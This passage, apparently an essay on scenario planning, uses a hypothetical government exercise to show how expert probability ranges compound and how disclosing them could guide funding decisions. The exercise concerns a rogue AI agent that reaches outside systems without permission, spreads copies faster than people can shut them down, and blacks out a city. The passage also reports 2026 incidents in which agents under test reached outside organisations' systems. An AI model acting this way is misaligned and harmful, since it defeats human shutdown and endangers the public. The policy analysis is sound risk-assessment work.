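Nobody can grade the UK scenarios this way. The Office says that the real future "will include elements from each scenario", so almost nothing that happens would count against them. Suppose an organiser had given each of 20 unrelated events a 10% chance, and six of them happened. If those figures were right, six or more events would happen only about 1% of the time, so readers would have good reason to think the figures were too low. A group that publishes forecasts risks embarrassment when they are wrong, but it can also find out which of its assumptions to change.

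### Three assumptions behind one premise

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a government department plans an exercise in which a rogue AI agent causes a blackout within 18 months. For this to happen, three things must go wrong. The department asks several experts how likely each one is, given that the one before it has happened, and gets the following ranges.

| Assumption | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
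|---|---|---|
| An AI agent reaches outside computer systems without permission | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| If so, copies of it spread faster than people can shut them down | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| If so, the copies cut off a city's power for days | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Multiplying the lowest estimates gives

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000. Multiplying the highest gives

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06,

or about 1 in 17. The experts never differ by more than a factor of six on any one assumption, but their answers for the whole premise differ by a factor of 120. An expert at either end could honestly call the premise plausible, and the others would have no idea how far apart they were.

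The true spread may be smaller if the errors in the three estimates are unrelated, because estimates that are too high will often be offset by others that are too low. If each probability is drawn independently from its range, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, about nine in ten combined estimates fall between 1 in 700 and 1 in 50, a factor of 14. But an expert who is generally worried about AI will probably give high figures for all three, so the full spread could easily appear among the experts in a single exercise.

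Adding detail to the story widens the experts' disagreement. If the blackout must also happen during a cold winter, and the experts put the probability of that at 0.2 to 0.8, the range for the whole story runs from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 21. The highest estimate is now 480 times the lowest, up from 120 times.

### What happened in 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested at more than one AI developer reached real computer systems belonging to outside organisations. The exercises and scenarios described here had included no probability for such an event, so nobody can tell whether their organisers had overestimated or underestimated its likelihood.

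RAND's exercise, The Robot Insurgency, came closest to the real incidents. It takes place in late 2025 or early 2026 and begins with agents in systems where they shouldn't be, although the real incidents were far milder than its attack, which kills 26 people. In the UK scenarios, published in June 2026, AI that resists control is a central danger only in Take-Off, from 2029. In Slow Burn, agents unexpectedly delete emails or documents, and attackers sometimes hijack the agents. The Office warned that AI systems operating outside human control could do significant harm even without dramatic advances, but a reader who saw only the summaries might have thought the danger belonged only to the most extreme scenario.

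The incidents are evidence against any earlier judgment that such events were remote, which intelligence agencies define as a chance of 5% or less. If each of two developers had a 5% chance of an incident that year, and the chances were independent, both would have one only 0.25% of the time. The chances probably weren't independent, because developers use similar models and tests, but even one incident would have been surprising under that estimate. The incidents don't show that Take-Off has begun, because an agent can reach an outside system while pursuing the task its developer gave it, especially if the test is badly set up.

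Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, wrote that damaging AI incidents "may become a persistent feature of the environment". If that is right, we will soon have a reasonable estimate of how often small incidents happen, but not of how often large ones do. Suppose small incidents occur four times a year, frequency falls with damage as a power law with exponent α, and a real Robot Insurgency would do 10,000 times as much damage as a small incident. Its return period would be 25 years if α is 0.5, 2,500 years if α is 1, and 250,000 years if α is 1.5.

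The department that wrote down its three ranges can use the news to update its estimate. The first assumption has come true, so its probability is now 1, and the range for the whole premise becomes 0.005 to 0.12. The lower end has risen tenfold and the upper end has doubled, so the upper end is now 24 times the lower.

The incidents also bear on the second assumption. Suppose there have been four, and copies of the agent did not spread out of control in any of them. If each incident had a 30% chance of leading to uncontrolled spread, there would be a 24% chance of seeing none in four incidents. If each had a 5% chance, there would be an 81% chance of seeing none. The record is therefore about three times as likely under the lower figure, though future agents may be better at spreading. A department could not revise its estimate in this way if it had only called its premise plausible.

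### What an organiser could disclose

An organiser doesn't need a single best estimate to tell readers how likelihood entered the exercise. The department could publish four things.

First, it could name the class of events the story represents. A city can lose power for days because of a rogue AI agent, a criminal gang or a hostile state, and a backup supply helps in every case. The experts' range covers only outages caused by a rogue AI agent, so the chance of a days-long outage from any of these causes is higher than their range.

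It could also list what it left out as too unlikely, and say who decided. If its planners dropped a version in which the whole country loses power, readers should know whether engineers thought this couldn't happen or a senior official found it far-fetched. The list should separate these omissions from those made for other reasons, such as secrecy or lack of time.

The third item is the range of estimates, with the period they cover and the number of experts who contributed. The department should collect the estimates before the experts read the full story, since vivid detail can change their answers.

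Finally, it could specify which decisions the exercise can support. Suppose the blackout would cost $50 billion, and the department is considering three measures to cover the 18 months.

| Measure | Cost | Share of damage avoided | Break-even probability | Worth it at 0.0005 to 0.06? | Worth it at 0.005 to 0.12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response plan | $200,000 | 1% | 0.0004 | Yes | Yes |
| Rapid analysis team | $50 million | 10% | 0.01 | Depends | Depends |
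| Backup power | $2 billion | 50% | 0.08 | No | Depends |

The department can write the plan even if the most sceptical expert is right. Before the incidents, it couldn't justify the backup power on this premise alone, although storms and ordinary cyberattacks might have been reason enough. The exercise can't settle whether the analysis team is justified under either range. The department should say so instead of listing the team next to the plan as if the exercise supported both equally.

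An organiser who only wants to train staff can skip most of this disclosure. It becomes important when someone uses the exercise to ask for funding or new rules.

### Would a range become a headline?

The main objection is that people would quote these ranges as forecasts. A newspaper could report that officials see a 6% chance of an AI blackout, leaving out the lower end of the range, the number of experts and the date. Ministers might then tell the department to choose a milder premise next time, or to stop running exercises. Readers may also trust a published range more than it deserves, since the figures are only a few people's opinions.

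Organisers risk having their scenarios treated as predictions even if they don't give probabilities. The high-emissions climate pathway's designers gave it no probability, but the US president still treated it as a failed prediction.

The department could reduce the risk by giving the range only to decision-makers, although outsiders then couldn't check it. Or it could publish only the lower limit, saying that its experts all put the chance at 1 in 2,000 or more. That figure is enough to justify the response plan and makes a less dramatic headline than 6%.

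It could also publish the break-even probabilities without estimating the actual ones. For example, it could say that the analysis team is worth its cost if the chance of this blackout is above 1%. Readers would be unlikely to mistake that for a forecast. Ministers would still have to decide whether the chance is above 1%, but they would know what they were being asked to judge.
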